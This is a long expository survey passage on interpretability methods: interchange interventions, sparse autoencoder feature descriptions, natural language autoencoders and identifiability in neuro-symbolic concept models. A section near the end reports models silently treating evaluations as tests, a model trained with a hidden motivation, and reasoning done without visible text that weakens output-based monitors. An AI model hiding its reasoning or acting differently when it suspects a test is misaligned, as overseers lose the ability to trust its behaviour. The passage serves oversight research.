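Restricting the maps doesn't fully solve the problem. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Parasite Features* that even a linear map can pass the test by joining two directions that are unrelated in the network's normal operation, one that separates the inputs and another that changes the output.

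Their thought experiment starts with a language model that correctly matches verbs to singular and plural subjects. They add a neuron that records the subject's gender but isn't connected to anything later in the model, so the model's behaviour doesn't change. Suppose this neuron is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", while the value along a "number" direction is −0.5 for both. Suppose also that the model writes "are" instead of "is" when the number value is above zero.

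A map can now use the diagonal between the two directions, *u* = (1, 1)/√2. The base sentence about a man has activations (−1, −0.5), and the source sentence about a woman has (1, −0.5). The difference is (2, 0), and the part of it along the diagonal is (1, 1). The swap adds this part to the base activations, giving (0, 0.5), and the model writes "are". It looks as if the subject's gender controlled whether the verb is plural, although the gender neuron isn't connected to the output.

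The researchers found the same effect in a real model, the one-billion-parameter Pythia, without adding any neurons. They used a map only slightly more flexible than the usual one, which rotates the activations and then applies a linear transformation to two of the resulting dimensions. Swaps along the direction found with this map made the verb's number depend on the subject's gender, although English verbs do not agree with gender.

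The second example, unlike the first, was one that researchers had considered plausible. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. Adding 18 and 11 requires no carry. If a model has a "carry" component, copying its activation from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. In an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama, a direction found using the map had this effect.

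The researchers then removed the two dimensions that the map used. The model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at 99.1% on average. A model that relied on these dimensions to carry digits would have made far more mistakes. This is strong evidence against the label "carry", though not conclusive, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

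Their plots suggest also checking whether the inputs already differ along a direction that changes the output. For real subject-verb agreement, inputs with singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions of the plane that produce singular and plural verbs. For the two false features, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the direction that changed the output, so the network never used that difference until someone performed a swap.

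Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues had earlier described a special case, in which one direction has no effect on the output and the other is normally inactive. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that using such directions doesn't necessarily make an intervention misleading, and that the resulting explanation can still predict and control what the model does. This defence is reasonable if the aim is control, but weaker if the aim is to explain why the model gave a particular answer, since nobody performs a swap while the model is working normally.

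This objection applies mainly to components found by searching. A designer who assigns "pedestrian" to a particular neuron before training has no map to adjust, so a high swap accuracy can't come from picking a direction that happens to produce it.

### Several explanations for one network

A component can pass the test under one explanation of the network even when other explanations also pass. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough for them to list the possible explanations and count how many met the usual standards.

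Their main example was a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, which had learned the XOR of two bits. There are several ways to calculate XOR. A program can check that at least one bit is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it can check whether the first bit is 1 without the second, or the second without the first. These programs have different intermediate variables, so the neurons' labels would depend on which program was used.

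The researchers tested only two programs against all groups of neurons. They found 159 alignments with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, with some for each program. They also worked in the opposite direction, first looking for circuits, or parts of the network that could do the whole task alone, and then for logical descriptions of the neurons in them. They found 85 circuits, with an average of 535.8 consistent descriptions each, or 45,543 in total.

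Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one. The circuit search found even more, with the median rising from 38 to 910,000.

The totals include some milder conflicts. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same program in different parts of the network, but the network may simply do the same calculation twice. Perfect alignments for two different programs are a real problem, because the alignments don't show which label is right.

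It is also unclear how far the results apply to large models. The researchers trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone, but they could not list the explanations for the whole network. Training the small networks on several logic tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, though the effect levelled off after four tasks. Large models learn many tasks, so their components may have fewer interpretations than those of a network that only computes XOR.

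Méloux and colleagues consider whether explanations need to be unique. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different quantities but make the same predictions. An engineer who only wants to predict how a network will respond to a change could likewise use any explanation that passes the tests. If people do want a single explanation, they can't always get one by choosing the simplest, because several were often about equally simple. The researchers suggest stricter standards, such as requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's activity and to justify leaving any part out.

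Designers who choose the program and the alignment before training have the advantage of testing one specific explanation. If it fails, they know the component doesn't play the intended role. If it passes, another explanation may pass too, but theirs still correctly predicts what each swap will do.

### Inputs whose content is already known

An interchange intervention tests a component's role inside the computation, and different activations can play the same role. If the adder stored −(*x* + *y*) and a later weight reversed the sign, every swap would still produce the predicted output. According to *PLOT* (2026), a handle for intervening on a variable specifies an intervention, not a map from activations to the variable's values. The test also gives the same result whether the adder's numbers count apples or euros.

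To connect a component's role with something outside the network, the tester has to know what the inputs contain. In the adder, the source is (4, 5, 6), so the tester can work out that the first two digits add up to 9. In the task with four handwritten digits, the program included a set of concept annotations in the form of a look-up table that gave the correct digit for each image.

For the car whose extractor has swapped "red light" and "pedestrian", suppose the base image shows a green light and a clear road, and the source image shows a pedestrian crossing under a green light. If the label were correct, copying the "pedestrian" activation from the source into the base would make the car stop. But the component labelled "pedestrian" responds to red lights, so it is off in the source image, and the car goes.

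If there is one image for each of the eight combinations of the three concepts, there are 64 possible swaps of this component. The car gives the predicted answer in 52 of them, but that number is fairly high mostly because so many combinations mean "stop" anyway. Only eight of the swaps should change the car's decision, and the car gives the predicted answer in two of those.

The tester can find these errors only by knowing which images show pedestrians. Without annotations, the tester might take the component's own value as the truth and predict that moving an "off" value into the base will leave the car driving. All 64 swaps would then match the predictions, and the component would pass as the rule's "pedestrian" variable even though it responds to red lights.

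## Naming the features of a network that was trained without labels

Researchers who name a language model's components after training can change a description that turns out to be wrong and leave the network alone.

### Splitting activations into features

The labels given to a language model's components mostly describe features rather than single neurons. According to the superposition hypothesis, a language model has more features than its activations have dimensions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains that the features then overlap, and that each neuron takes part in many of them.

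A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It turns a list of activations *h* into a much longer list of feature values *z*, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activations from *z*:

*z* = ReLU(*Eh* + *b*), *ĥ* = *Dz* + *c*.

The columns of the matrix *D* are the feature directions. In a common version, training adjusts *E*, *D*, *b* and *c* to minimise

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ Σ *z*ᵢ.

The first term is the error in the reconstructed activations. The second adds a penalty for every active feature, and λ sets the size of that penalty. Neither term refers to a human concept, so researchers have to find out after training whether a feature corresponds to one.

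### Writing a description and scoring it

There can be millions of features, so researchers use language models to name them. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes the standard procedure, in which one model writes a description from passages that activate a feature, and another tests the description by using it to predict the feature's activations on new text. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* presents an open-source version with five more ways to score a description.

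The choice of passages matters a great deal, both for describing a feature and for testing the description. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), two language models described features and tested each other's descriptions. The describing model received up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the feature's nonzero activations. The test used passages from other articles, with up to 50 active ones spread over the quarters and 50 random inactive ones.

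The weaker quarters are needed because a model that reads only a feature's strongest examples can describe the feature too narrowly. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes a neuron that activates strongly on the Titanic and weakly on sea voyages in general and the steam engines of the period. If a model saw only the strongest examples of a hypothetical feature like this, it would write "mentions of the Titanic".

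Suppose the testers have 40 active passages, ten from each quarter, and 40 random inactive ones. Using this description, the second model marks all ten passages in the strongest quarter as active, then four, one and none in the weaker quarters, and none of the inactive passages. Precision is the share of marked passages that really are active, and recall is the share of active passages that the model marks:

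precision = 15/15 = 100%, recall = 15/40 = 37.5%.

If the testers had used only the strongest quarter, recall would have been 100% too, and the description would have looked perfect.

A model that reads examples from every quarter might write "ships and sea voyages" instead. Suppose the second model then marks ten, nine, seven and four of the active passages in the four quarters, and two inactive ones. Recall doubles to 75%, and precision is 30/32, or 94%.

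Random inactive passages are an easy test, since hardly any of them mention ships. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* therefore adds harder passages, on which the feature is off but a similar feature is on. Suppose the testers swap in 40 inactive passages about cargo ports and naval battles. The broad description gives 20 false positives, while the narrow one gives only one, a passage that mentions the Titanic.

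| Description | Recall, strongest quarter | Recall, all quarters | Precision, random inactive passages | Precision, harder inactive passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mentions of the Titanic" | 100% | 37.5% | 100% | 94% |
| "Ships and sea voyages" | 100% | 75% | 94% | 60% |

The feature responds to something narrower than ships and broader than the Titanic, so neither description is right. The researchers can use the scores to see whether to make each description narrower or broader.

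Even the 94% is higher than it would be on ordinary text, because the feature was active on half of the test passages. Suppose it is active on only 100 of 10,000 ordinary passages. The broad description would correctly mark 75 of those 100, but at the same 5% false-alarm rate it would also mark 495 of the 9,900 inactive ones, so only 13% of the marked passages would be active. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports its scores as AUROC, the probability that the second model ranks a random active passage above a random inactive one. AUROC doesn't depend on how common activation is, so it can't reveal this problem either.

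A good score may also have little to do with the description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) concerns what its subtitle calls "structural shortcuts" in the data used for scoring. For example, if every active passage ended with a noun and the inactive ones ended anywhere, a model could learn to tell them apart without using the description. One check is to give the second model a description of a different feature and see whether the score falls to chance, much as shuffling the annotations revealed the problem with the label-free bottleneck model.

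*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) evaluates features without using descriptions of them. In its intruder test, a rater sees several passages that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and has to pick the odd one out. Success shows that the activating passages have something recognisable in common, even if nobody has found the words for it. It can't support any particular name for the feature, because the test doesn't involve one.

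### Early tests on neurons

Researchers knew that top examples could mislead before anyone automated the descriptions. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a neuron's top examples could suggest one clear concept in one collection of text and a different concept in another. They attributed this partly to the narrow range of sentences in any one collection, and recommended testing every hypothesis on several.

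Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated the labelling of neurons in 2023. They had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons in the older GPT-2 XL, then guess each neuron's activation on every word from the description alone. They scored each description by the correlation between the guesses and the real activations, which reached 0.8 for just over 1,000 neurons. Cammarata, who started the project, recalls that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure it used.

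Jing Huang and colleagues then tested some of these descriptions more strictly. They checked whether a neuron was active on all and only the texts that referred to the concept in its description, and whether intervening on the neuron changed how the model handled that concept. Even the descriptions given with the most confidence had high error rates, and the interventions had little or no effect.

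Cammarata now thinks that neurons are far easier to understand than these results suggested. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron) had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Some of the change from 1.7% comes from using different criteria. Cammarata says the figure depends on how weak an activation one includes and on what one regards as a single thing. For example, the Titanic neuron has one function only if steam engines count as an offshoot of the Titanic.

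A comparison between image networks is better evidence that some of the change is real. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, which early interpretability researchers studied closely, were easy to interpret. Cammarata reports that 99–100% of last-layer neurons were easy to interpret in a network with the same size and training data but ordinary improvements to the architecture.

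If a network makes little use of weak activations, it matters less that a description fits them badly. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises related work from Cammarata's company, Goodfire, in which removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised a language model's loss by only 2.9%. This is a fair reason to care more about the strong activations, but the loss is an average over many passages, so it could hide a large effect on a few. testingthewaters also recalls that researchers wanted interpretability partly to anticipate what models do in unexpected situations. A description's good fit on ordinary text is weaker evidence about those situations, for the reason Bolukbasi and colleagues gave.

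### A feature that skips some of its own words

Features from a sparse autoencoder can fail in a way that their examples don't show. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), David Chanin and colleagues looked for features that recognise a word's first letter. They found one that seemed to mean "starts with S" but stayed off for the word "short". A feature specific to "short" was on instead, and it also carried the first-letter information. They named this failure "feature absorption".

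The penalty for using features explains why this happens. Suppose the network's activations for "short" are *s* + *t*, where *s* is the direction for "starts with S" and *t* is the direction for everything else about the word. Both have length 1 and they are at right angles. An autoencoder with one feature along *s* and another along *t* has to use both, each with a value of 1, so the penalty is 2λ. If the second feature points along (*s* + *t*)/√2 instead, it can rebuild the same activations alone with a value of √2, and the penalty is only about 1.41λ. Both versions rebuild the activations perfectly, so training favours the second, in which "starts with S" is off for "short". The feature along *s* remains because the autoencoder still uses it for other words.

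The same could happen to a feature that researchers had named "pedestrian". If the network also had a feature for children, that feature could absorb the information that a child in the road is a pedestrian, and the "pedestrian" feature would stay off for children. A monitor that tracked only the "pedestrian" feature would then miss children even though the network had detected them.

The standard procedure is badly suited to catching this. Every example that activates the feature shows a pedestrian, so the description looks right and recall is high. The missing children would lower only precision, and only if some inactive test examples happened to contain them. A more effective test is to write new examples and see whether the feature activates. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* did this with text that a language model wrote to resemble a feature's active passages, and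 found that many features that looked interpretable often failed to activate. The problem was worse in larger autoencoders. Absorption may be part of the reason, since a larger dictionary has room for more specific features like "short".

### Describing what a feature does to the output

A description based on the passages where a feature is active covers only what turns the feature on. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, points out that a feature may predict a text's sentiment, may let researchers steer the model's sentiment, or may be what the model itself uses to judge sentiment. Each claim needs its own test, and the last needs interventions like the swaps in the adder.

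Yoav Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) tested standard descriptions of features by turning the features up and checking whether the output changed to match. The descriptions often failed to capture the effect, so the researchers wrote new ones from the words that became more likely when a feature was turned up. The new descriptions predicted a feature's effects better, and combining the two kinds worked best for predicting both what activates a feature and how it affects the output.

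Some of the Titanic neuron's activations looked unrelated to the ship, but Cammarata found that the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" was about to come next. A tool that used only the preceding text had flagged these activations as a separate function.

A feature in an image model can be explained with pictures instead of words. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) gives a model sets of pictures, such as those that activate a feature most and least, or versions of a picture with the feature amplified and suppressed. The model then predicts which of two new images activates the feature more. Pictures keep detail that a short description loses, but an engineer who wants to write a report or a rule still has to put them into words.

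### Whether another training run finds the same features

Two autoencoders trained on the same activations can find different features, which suggests that the features are not simply there to be found. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. When the autoencoders had 131,000 features and were trained on part of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features were shared. Other designs are more consistent. Xiangchen Song and colleagues tested autoencoders that allow only a fixed number of features to be on at once, and reported an average match of 0.80, on a scale where 1 means identical features.

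A feature found in only one run can still have an accurate description, because the description concerns that feature's own activations. But when runs share few features, the list of described features from one run is not a complete inventory of the concepts the network uses. A concept missing from the list, such as "pedestrian", might have appeared in another run.

According to the survey, finding the same feature in several runs also doesn't validate its meaning on its own. Absorption shows why. If two autoencoders are trained with the same penalty for using features, that penalty favors leaving "short" out of "starts with S" in both. Both could therefore learn the same feature, and its name could need the same correction in each.

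### Revising the name

Sharkey and colleagues treat validation as a separate step, after researchers have split a network into parts and described them. They cite methods that automatically revise descriptions in response to counterexamples, as researchers did by hand when they changed "mentions of the Titanic" to "ships and sea voyages". Researchers need to test each revised description on new passages, because it will score well on the ones they used to revise it.

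Researchers can name a feature after seeing what it responds to, which is the main advantage over a label fixed in advance. If a feature turns out to respond to upright moving shapes, they can call it "upright moving shapes" and have learned something true about the network. The car's "pedestrian" variable was named before training, so if training gives it another meaning, it doesn't do what the designers' rule requires.

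The freedom is less useful to anyone who needs a particular concept. Someone writing a rule about pedestrians can't use a feature for upright moving shapes, even if its name is accurate. Also, not every feature has a good short name. Researchers can often raise a description's score by making it longer or vaguer, but a vague description may fit many unrelated features equally well, which the survey calls descriptive collision.

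### Translating activations directly into text

Some newer methods skip the list of features and train a language model to describe a whole set of activations in words. *LatentQA* describes a model that answers open-ended questions about another model's activations. Later versions are called activation oracles. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), these could recover secrets that researchers had trained into a model but that never appeared in its conversations.

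Training an oracle requires questions with known answers, and researchers often don't know what a set of activations contains. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to train without them. They use two adapted copies of the model under study. One, the verbaliser, turns activations *h* into a text, and the other, the reconstructor, turns the text back into activations *ĥ*. Training rewards the pair when *ĥ* is close to *h*. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained,

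1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²),

where *h̄* is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always output *h̄* would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. After practice on summaries of the source text, the pair scored 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

A good reconstruction doesn't prove that the text is true. The two copies could in principle develop a private code, as the translation networks did when "punk" came to mean "child". The researchers discourage this by penalising text that strays too far from the verbaliser's starting point, but as Lee and colleagues found with their language-model constraint, text can read normally and still be about the wrong thing. Even without a code, a text may contain enough information to identify the right activations without explaining what the model is doing with them.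 *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* makes roughly this criticism in its title.

Researchers therefore test the explanations in other ways, the simplest of which is to compare them with the model's input. For a prompt about a rabbit and a carrot, one explanation quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such errors usually affected the details rather than the general theme, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the explanations for several neighbouring words.

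*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) separates two ways a text can fail, by leaving out information that was in the activations or by adding plausible details that weren't. It tests for these failures by having a separate model answer questions about the source using only the text. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) instead compares answers with reference answers. Its method scored 0.25 overall on ROUGE-L, which measures shared wording on a scale from 0 to 1. A correct answer in different words also scores low, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean the answers were wrong.

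Interventions can test whether an explanation's content affects the model. The rabbit prompt was the first line of a couplet, and its explanation suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 was already preparing to end the next line with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the explanation to mention a mouse instead, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own. The model then stopped rhyming on "rabbit" and often ended the line with "mouse" or "house", though the edit worked only about half the time. This supports the explanation's main theme but not each of its sentences, because the researchers changed every mention of the rabbit at once.

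The claims that matter most for safety are the hardest to check. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that explanations contained signs that Claude was treating the situation as a test in 16% of cases in an evaluation of destructive behaviour while coding, although Claude never said so in its output. The figure was 26% on a popular set of coding problems and less than 1% in real conversations. There is no known answer to check any single case against. But the rate was higher in tests than in real use, as expected, and it fell when researchers made the tests more realistic.

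*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* also points out that the verbaliser starts as a copy of the monitored model and so shares its expectations. If the text mentions suspicion of a test, that might come from the activations or from the verbaliser's own guess about what that kind of transcript calls for.

The method is useful for finding leads. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the explanations suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This led researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. They could inspect the data directly, so the finding didn't rest on the explanations. In another test, an automated auditor examined a model that had deliberately been given a hidden motivation. It identified the motivation 12–15% of the time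 with the explanations, even without access to the training data, and less than 3% of the time without them. Anthropic considers that a meaningful advance, though the auditor still failed in at least 85% of attempts.

The verbaliser writes hundreds of tokens for each set of activations, so in May 2026 it took too much compute to run over whole transcripts or for large-scale monitoring during training. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that by December Anthropic was running production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text. The team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. It wants them partly because written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide to what models do. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning,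 so a monitor that reads only the model's words has less information.

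## Designing training so that only the intended meaning fits

All the checks so far start from a trained network. Designers of a neuro-symbolic system can act earlier, because they choose the rule, the training data and the form of the concept extractor. If they choose these so that every wrong meaning produces some wrong task answers, a system that learns the right answers must also learn the right meanings. They can test whether their choices meet this condition before training anything. This is the strongest reply to the argument that names add nothing, because it would let people trust the names without looking inside the network. Krueger had this kind of justified confidence in mind in the exchange with Wentworth.

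### The identifiability theorem

If the counting formula gives *N* = 1, only the intended remapping fits the task answers, so there is no consistent shortcut. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, proved that under certain assumptions this also rules out inconsistent shortcuts, such as an extractor that swaps pedestrians and red lights only at night. When the designers supply the rule, the theorem is:

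If *N* = 1, every extractor *f* with the lowest possible loss satisfies *f*(*x*) = *h*(*x*) for almost every image *x* from the training distribution.

Here *h* is the intended extractor. The theorem's name comes from statistics, where something is identifiable if unlimited data would leave only one possible answer about it.

The proof treats an inconsistent extractor as a mixture of consistent remappings. For instance, the extractor that goes wrong at night mixes the intended remapping with the swap. One assumption, called extremality, ensures that a mixture can fit all the answers only if each remapping in it does. So if only the intended remapping fits, no inconsistent extractor can.

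Experiments agree with the theorem. Bortolotti and colleagues gave DeepProbLog the correct rule and had it read each digit separately, which leaves no shortcuts when the task is to add two digits. On that task it scored 98 for its answers and 99 for its concepts. When it only had to say whether the sum was odd or even, it scored 99 for its answers and 43 for its concepts. By the formula, nearly 20 million remappings fit the odd-or-even task, since the extractor can, for example, read any even digit as any other even digit. On a third task, about objects in generated scenes, the scores were 99 and 25.

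A task with *N* = 1 would also keep labels from drifting along a path of zero loss, because any change of meaning would raise the loss. This holds only while the rule and the data stay the same, so designers who add a task have to recount *N*.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that each image determines the true concept values. A pedestrian behind a parked van breaks this assumption, because nobody could tell from the image that the pedestrian is there.

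The concepts must also determine the right answer, and the answers in the training data must follow the rule. Suppose the answers come from human drivers, and one driver stopped at a green light because a ball had rolled into the road. The car has no concept for balls, so its extractor can fit this answer only by reporting a red light or a pedestrian that isn't there, or by missing the green light. After enough such images, "pedestrian" could come to mean "anything in the road that drivers stop for". The count wouldn't reveal this to the designers, because they calculate it as if the list of concepts were complete.

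Extremality requires that mixing two combinations with different answers lowers the system's confidence in its answer. DeepProbLog meets this condition. Suppose the correct answer is "go", and the extractor gives a probability of 0.6 to the "go" combination and 0.4 to a "stop" combination. The answer "go" then gets only 0.6, so the loss pushes the extractor to move probability away from the "stop" combination. A final layer that rounded its answer to certainty would violate extremality, because it would give "go" a probability of 1 in the same case, and the extractor could leave 0.4 on the wrong combination without increasing the loss. According to Marconato and colleagues, Semantic Loss satisfies extremality, as do Logic Tensor Networks with suitable operators, but concept bottleneck models in general do not.

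Real systems rarely reach the lowest possible loss, and the theorem does not apply to systems that often get answers wrong, as DeepProbLog did on the BDD-OIA driving images.

Designers also have to know which combinations of concepts occur in the training data, and without annotations they may be guessing. Eight well-chosen annotated images would show that all eight combinations occur in the car example, but the 21 concepts of BDD-OIA have about two million combinations. Even if every assumption holds, the guarantee covers only images like those in the training data.

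### Rules that separate the concepts

Marconato and colleagues show the rule's effect with two yes/no concepts, *C*₁ and *C*₂. If the answer is 2*C*₁ + *C*₂, the four combinations give 0, 1, 2 and 3, so each answer has only one explanation and *N* = 1. If the answer is *C*₁ OR *C*₂, three combinations give the answer 1, and the extractor can report each of them as any of the three, so *N* = 3³ = 27.

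The first rule works because each answer identifies one combination of concept values. Recording an answer of 2, for example, also records that *C*₁ is yes and *C*₂ is no. If the extractor can learn any remapping, *N* is 1 only if every answer has exactly one combination, so the task answers must contain as much information as full concept annotations.

Designers can get part of the benefit by adding a fact to the rule. If the car's rule also states that a red and a green light are never on together, this rules out a clean swap, because the swapped extractor would report both lights when a pedestrian crosses on green. Six combinations remain, five of which mean "stop", so *N* falls from 823,543 to 5⁵ = 3,125. This requires no extra annotations, but someone has to know which fact to add, and some rules, such as addition, can't be made stricter without becoming different rules.

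Another option is to train the system on a second task that uses the same concepts. In the earlier example with two training sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, there were 60 ways to read the four digits. If the system also has to say whether the first digit is larger, 15 of these still fit. If it has to give the product instead, four fit, because swapping 4 and 5 changes neither their sum nor their product, and the same is true of 3 and 2. Marconato and colleagues say that only the intended reading fits. Subtraction would be a better second task, since it depends on the order of the digits and leaves only the intended reading. The drawback of adding a task is that someone has to record a second answer for every example.

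### Wider data

New combinations can remove shortcuts when the rule treats the concepts differently, as when the example 5 + 5 = 10 fixed the reading of 5. But even when the data determine every concept, the system may learn some much better than others. Marconato and colleagues describe work by Tsamoura and colleagues (2025) on a task whose answer is the larger of two digits. If the digits are equally common, 19% of pairs have the answer 9 and only 1% have the answer 0, so the system gets far more practice at recognising 9. If the designers instead collect equal numbers of each answer, 0 becomes the easiest digit to learn, because the answer is 0 only when both images show a 0, so each of those examples in effect labels both images.

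### Reading each object separately

Restricting the extractor's input often removes more shortcuts than changing the rule. In the digit experiments, having the extractor process each digit separately cut the share of models that learned a shortcut from nearly all to none. The car's designers could similarly use one network that receives only the traffic light and another that receives only the road. Each row of the table adds one measure to those above it and gives the formula's result for the car.

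| Measure | Shortcuts left |
|---|---|
| The original rule, with all eight combinations in the data | 823,542 |
| The rule states that red and green are never on together | 3,124 |
| Separate networks read the light and the road | 3 |
| The car must also sound a chime exactly when the light is red | 0 |

The third measure is enough to fix the meaning of "pedestrian". When the light is green, the car has to go if the road is clear and stop if someone is crossing. The network that reads the light can't distinguish these cases, so the network that reads the road has to output "pedestrian" in one and not in the other. The three remaining shortcuts only confuse a red light with no light, and the chime removes them.

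An advantage of the approach is that nobody had to annotate pedestrians in this example. But the right answers for the chime amount to annotations of red lights. The designers also need a reliable way to separate the traffic light from the road in each image. Marconato and colleagues note that doing this for BDD-OIA takes either boxes drawn around the objects, which are seldom available, or a separate object detector, which introduces its own errors. Such detectors usually learn from images in which people have marked the objects, so people may still have done the annotation, only earlier.

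### Concept annotations

A concept annotation only fixes the meaning of the combination it shows. If the car's designers annotate images of five of the seven "stop" combinations, a flexible extractor that reads whole images can still label each of the other two as any of the seven, which leaves 7² = 49 remappings. Ruling out every shortcut with annotations requires annotating every combination, unless separate reading lets the system transfer what it learned from one combination to another.

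Annotations are also not enough when the system learns its own rule. Bortolotti and colleagues trained a concept bottleneck model to predict whether the sum of two digits was odd or even, but left out all pairs in which an even digit came before an odd one. Without annotations, the model scored 99 on the kinds of pairs it had seen and 1 on the missing kind. It had probably learned something like subtracting the second digit's parity from the first's, which works for every pair in training. Full concept annotations raised the score on the missing kind only to 40. When the researchers also trained the rule on the true concept values, the score rose to 97.

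### Rebuilding the input

A reconstruction penalty needs no annotations. The designers add a decoder, a network that redraws the input from the concept values, and penalise the difference between the drawing and the original. An extractor that reads both 2 and 5 as "4" then does badly, because the decoder receives the same value for both digits and can't redraw each correctly. Of the 60 readings in the example with two training sums, 24 merge digits in this way. The other 36 keep all four digits distinct, so the penalty doesn't favour the intended reading over the 35 wrong ones.

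The method is hardly practical for driving. Three yes/no values contain almost nothing about the buildings, cars and weather in a street scene, so the drawing would be poor whatever the values meant.

Other methods without annotations have similar limits. Entropy maximisation rewards an extractor for using all the concept combinations about equally often, which discourages merging but not swapping. Contrastive learning trains the extractor to give the same concepts for altered copies of an image. Bortolotti and colleagues tried both methods, as well as reconstruction, on models that also learned their rule. None of the three improved the concept scores on the odd-or-even task, alone or combined, although contrastive learning did reduce merging.

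### Anchoring each concept to one image

The most economical use of annotations so far is to give the system one or a few labelled images of each concept. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, used prototypes for this. A network turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that should be similar for similar images. The prototype *z*_c of a concept *c* is the average embedding of its labelled images. For a new image *x* with embedding *e*(*x*), the probability of *c* is

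exp(−‖*e*(*x*) − *z*_c‖²) / Σ over *k* of exp(−‖*e*(*x*) − *z*_k‖²),

where *k* runs over the competing concepts. If there are two and the squared distances are 1 and 4, the nearer concept gets a probability of 0.95. During training, the network has to satisfy the rule and also keep labelled images close to their own prototypes.

With one labelled example per concept, this raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 4 to 96 on the sums of even pairs and odd pairs, and from 25 to 94 on the patterns of shapes.

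*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* describes a version that doesn't need a new loss function for each task. For two images with the answer 10, the program lists the nine pairs of digits that add up to 10 and scores each pair by how well the images match the labelled ones. It then trains the network towards the best-scoring pairs. After training on sums of two even or two odd digits, it read 96% of digits correctly in mixed pairs, which it had never seen. A similar search without labelled images read 27% correctly. On small Sudoku boards, which the system only had to judge valid or invalid, the figures were 99% and 32%. The labelled images may not explain the whole gap, since a version of the new method without them still read 90% of the Sudoku digits correctly.

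One labelled image can be enough under an assumption that Andolfi and Giunchiglia call separability, which means that all images of a concept lie closest to the same prototype, even if it is the wrong one. If all the 3s already form one group, labelling a single 3 names the whole group correctly. Marconato and colleagues report that under this assumption, one labelled image per concept reduces the number of consistent shortcuts as much as full annotation would.

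The assumption, like that of the visual Sudoku method that grouped digits by appearance, is less plausible for dashboard images. Andolfi and Giunchiglia still reported better concepts on BDD-OIA. However, Marconato and colleagues list ten kinds of remedy for shortcuts, and only four, including full annotations and prototypes, had been tried on BDD-OIA. None of the four removed all the shortcuts.

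### When task answers are enough

Some tasks need no annotations. As Marconato and colleagues explain, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied systems that use the same classifier to read each of *k* objects, such as two digits, and then apply a known rule. Their condition for doing without annotations is that the rule gives a different answer for each value that all *k* objects can share.

Addition passes this test because adding a digit to itself gives a different answer for each digit, from 0 for two 0s to 18 for two 9s. XOR fails because two 0s and two 1s both give 0, so flipping every bit doesn't change the answer. The XOR of three bits passes, since three 0s give 0 and three 1s give 1, which agrees with the earlier experiments.

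Repeated values expose a consistent misreading. Suppose a classifier reads a share *q* of 3s as 7s. When both images show a 3, it misreads both with probability *q*², which gives a sum of 14 instead of 6. The task with sums of even pairs and odd pairs had no examples with two equal digits, so it lacked this check.

Unlike the identifiability theorem, the result covers systems that make some mistakes. When the condition holds and the answer error rate is small, the concept error rate is at most a constant times the *k*-th root of the answer error rate. Ignoring the constant, an answer error of 1% allows a concept error of 10% for two objects and 32% for four. To halve the permitted concept error, designers need about four times as many training examples for two objects and sixteen times as many for four.

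The car doesn't fit this setting, because its concepts are different properties of one image and not several objects of the same kind.

### Checking a task before training

The tool countrss from Bortolotti and colleagues estimates *N* by counting the solutions of a logical formula. Each solution is a yes/no grid representing one remapping, with a row for each true concept value and a column for each reported value. The estimate is close to *N* with high probability.

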